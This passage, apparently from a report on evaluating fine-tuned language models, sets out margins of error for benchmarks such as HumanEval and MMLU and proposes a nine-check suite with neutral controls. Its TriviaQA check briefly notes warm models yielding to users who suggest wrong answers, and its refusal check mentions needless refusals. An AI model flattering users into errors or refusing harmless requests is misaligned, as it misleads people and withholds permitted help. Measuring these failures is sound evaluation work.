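| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Margin for independent runs, in points | Margin for paired answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 60% | 11 | 5 |
| MGSM, one language | 250 | 70% | 8 | 4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 75% | 5 | 3 |
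| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 3 | 2 |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 70% | 1 | 0.5 |

Pairing more than halves the margin of error on HumanEval and requires no extra testing, as long as the developer saves the result for each question. The benefit shrinks as more answers change between right and wrong. If 42% of answers changed this way on a test with 70% accuracy, pairing would hardly help.

A real loss equal to the margin would be statistically significant only about half the time. A loss must be about 1.4 times the margin to be detected four times out of five, which is roughly 15 points on HumanEval with independent runs and 7 points with paired answers.

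Costa and Vicente took four questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and asked each of the 228 questions ten times. Repeating the questions makes the score on them more precise but gives little information about performance on the thousands left out. If 10% of answers changed, the margin of error on 228 questions would be about 4 points even in a paired comparison, so it isn't surprising that drops of 2.3 points in two models were not significant.

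Dividing a test into parts also widens the margin of error. CapTrack uses 500 MGSM problems across ten languages, or about 50 per language. At 70% accuracy, the margin for comparing two independent runs in one language is 18 points. The test is large enough to give an overall multilingual score, but it can't reliably show whether accuracy fell further in Thai than in Swahili.

These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change its scores by several points, as in the Greek experiment described earlier. A claim about a training method therefore needs more than one trained model, however many questions the test has.

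### A small suite

Joshi and colleagues give the best evidence that a few tests can largely replace a larger suite. They tested all 84 sets of three abilities from their nine. On the science task, 23 of these sets led to the same choice of recipe as the full suite for both training methods. Twelve of the 23 also led to the same choices on the other two tasks, and using even the worst of the 23 meant losing less than 1.4 points of combined gain and retention.

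That result concerns choosing between recipes for the same model. It doesn't justify leaving out other languages, calibration or multi-turn conversations, since none of the nine abilities covered them. In CapTrack, where the models and data varied more, a loss in one ability was usually a poor predictor of losses in others. The suite below therefore includes at least one check for each kind of loss supported by good evidence.

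| Check | How to run it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option scoring on the full test, plus written answers to about 1,000 questions | It measures knowledge precisely, and the written answers show whether the format is causing trouble |
| GSM8K | Written solutions, with strict and flexible scoring | Training on one-word answers lowered it by 10 to 17 points in three models whose MMLU scores rose |
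| HumanEval and MBPP | Pool the tasks and sort failures by error message | Coding results after fine-tuning range from small gains to a loss of half the score |
| IFEval | Use its automatic checks | Instruction following is often among the first abilities to fall |
| MGSM | Score the answer and the language of the reply, in languages that users write | A model can solve more problems than before and still stop replying in Russian |
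| Calibration | Compute ECE and AUROC from the MMLU option probabilities, and ask for stated confidence on the written answers | Accuracy can rise while confidence becomes less reliable |
| Two-turn dialogues | Make the second request depend on the first, and have another model grade the reply | Multi-turn scores fell by 10% to 17% in two of CapTrack's three model families |
| TriviaQA | Written answers, repeated with an emotional user who suggests a wrong answer | Warm models that did well on MMLU and GSM8K made more errors on questions like these |
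| Refusals | Use both harmful and harmless requests | A higher refusal rate can mean better safety or needless refusals |

Tests that require written answers are essential because fine-tuning usually harms these answers more than multiple-choice ones. Pooling HumanEval with the 427 MBPP tasks in CapTrack also makes the coding result more precise. The combined 591 tasks cut the margin of error for independent runs from 11 points to less than 6.

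Measuring calibration takes little extra work. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the usual measures need only a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers divide answers into bins, so they must use the same bins before and after training.

The dialogue check is the weakest of the nine. CapTrack takes its dialogues from MT-Bench and StructFlowBench, which together have only 235, and the result depends on the grading model. The check can detect a serious breakdown but not a slight one.

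#### The neutral control

The developer should run every check on three models: the original, the model with the new behavior, and a neutral control trained with the same recipe on the same conversations. For example, if GSM8K scores are 80% for the original, 74% for the control and 73% for a warm model, fine-tuning on those conversations accounts for 6 of the 7 points lost, and the remaining point is too small to attribute to warmth. Without the control, the developer might attribute the whole loss to warmth and try to fix the tone instead of the training recipe or data.

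The control matters just as much for large losses. Costa and Vicente found that the large drop in Qwen3-235B's coherence also occurred after training on secure code.

If nine independent checks each have a 5% chance of showing a significant change when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Developers should decide in advance how large a loss they would act on, and repeat any surprising result with new questions or a second training run.

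#### What it would still miss

No one has tested this suite as a whole, and it has gaps. It doesn't measure whether a model can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, read long documents, cite sources or use several tools in a row. MGSM covers ten languages besides English, so a model could lose Ukrainian or Greek without its MGSM score changing. The suite's dialogues have only two turns, so they would miss problems that appear only in longer conversations. TriviaQA may miss losses of rare facts, which models seem to lose more easily than common ones.

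The coding tests are narrow too. Shibaev and colleagues evaluated models fine-tuned to resolve reported issues in software projects and found that the gains generally didn't carry over to other coding tasks, even within the same project. If gains are that specific, losses could be as well, and tests that use short Python functions may not reveal them. A developer should add a test built from requests by the product's users.

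#### Why keep MMLU?

MMLU is too stable to reveal losses reliably on its own, but it is still worth running. With about 14,000 questions, it can detect a loss of 1 or 2 points that would be indistinguishable from noise on a test as small as HumanEval or IFEval. Scoring the answer options also takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to write anything.

Fine-tuning does sometimes lower scores on knowledge tests. The Llama 8B model trained to be warm lost 8.6 points on MMLU but kept its GSM8K score, and a Qwen3 model trained on data about invented authors lost nearly 20 points on MMLU. A suite without a knowledge test would miss these losses, and it couldn't be used to check whether mathematics and code degrade more than knowledge.

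MMLU also helps explain losses on other tests. If a model still chooses the right options but can no longer write the same answers, the problem is probably how it responds, and a different prompt or a little retraining may fix it. If it does worse at both, the knowledge may be harder for the model to retrieve, and the developer has more reason to return to the original weights.
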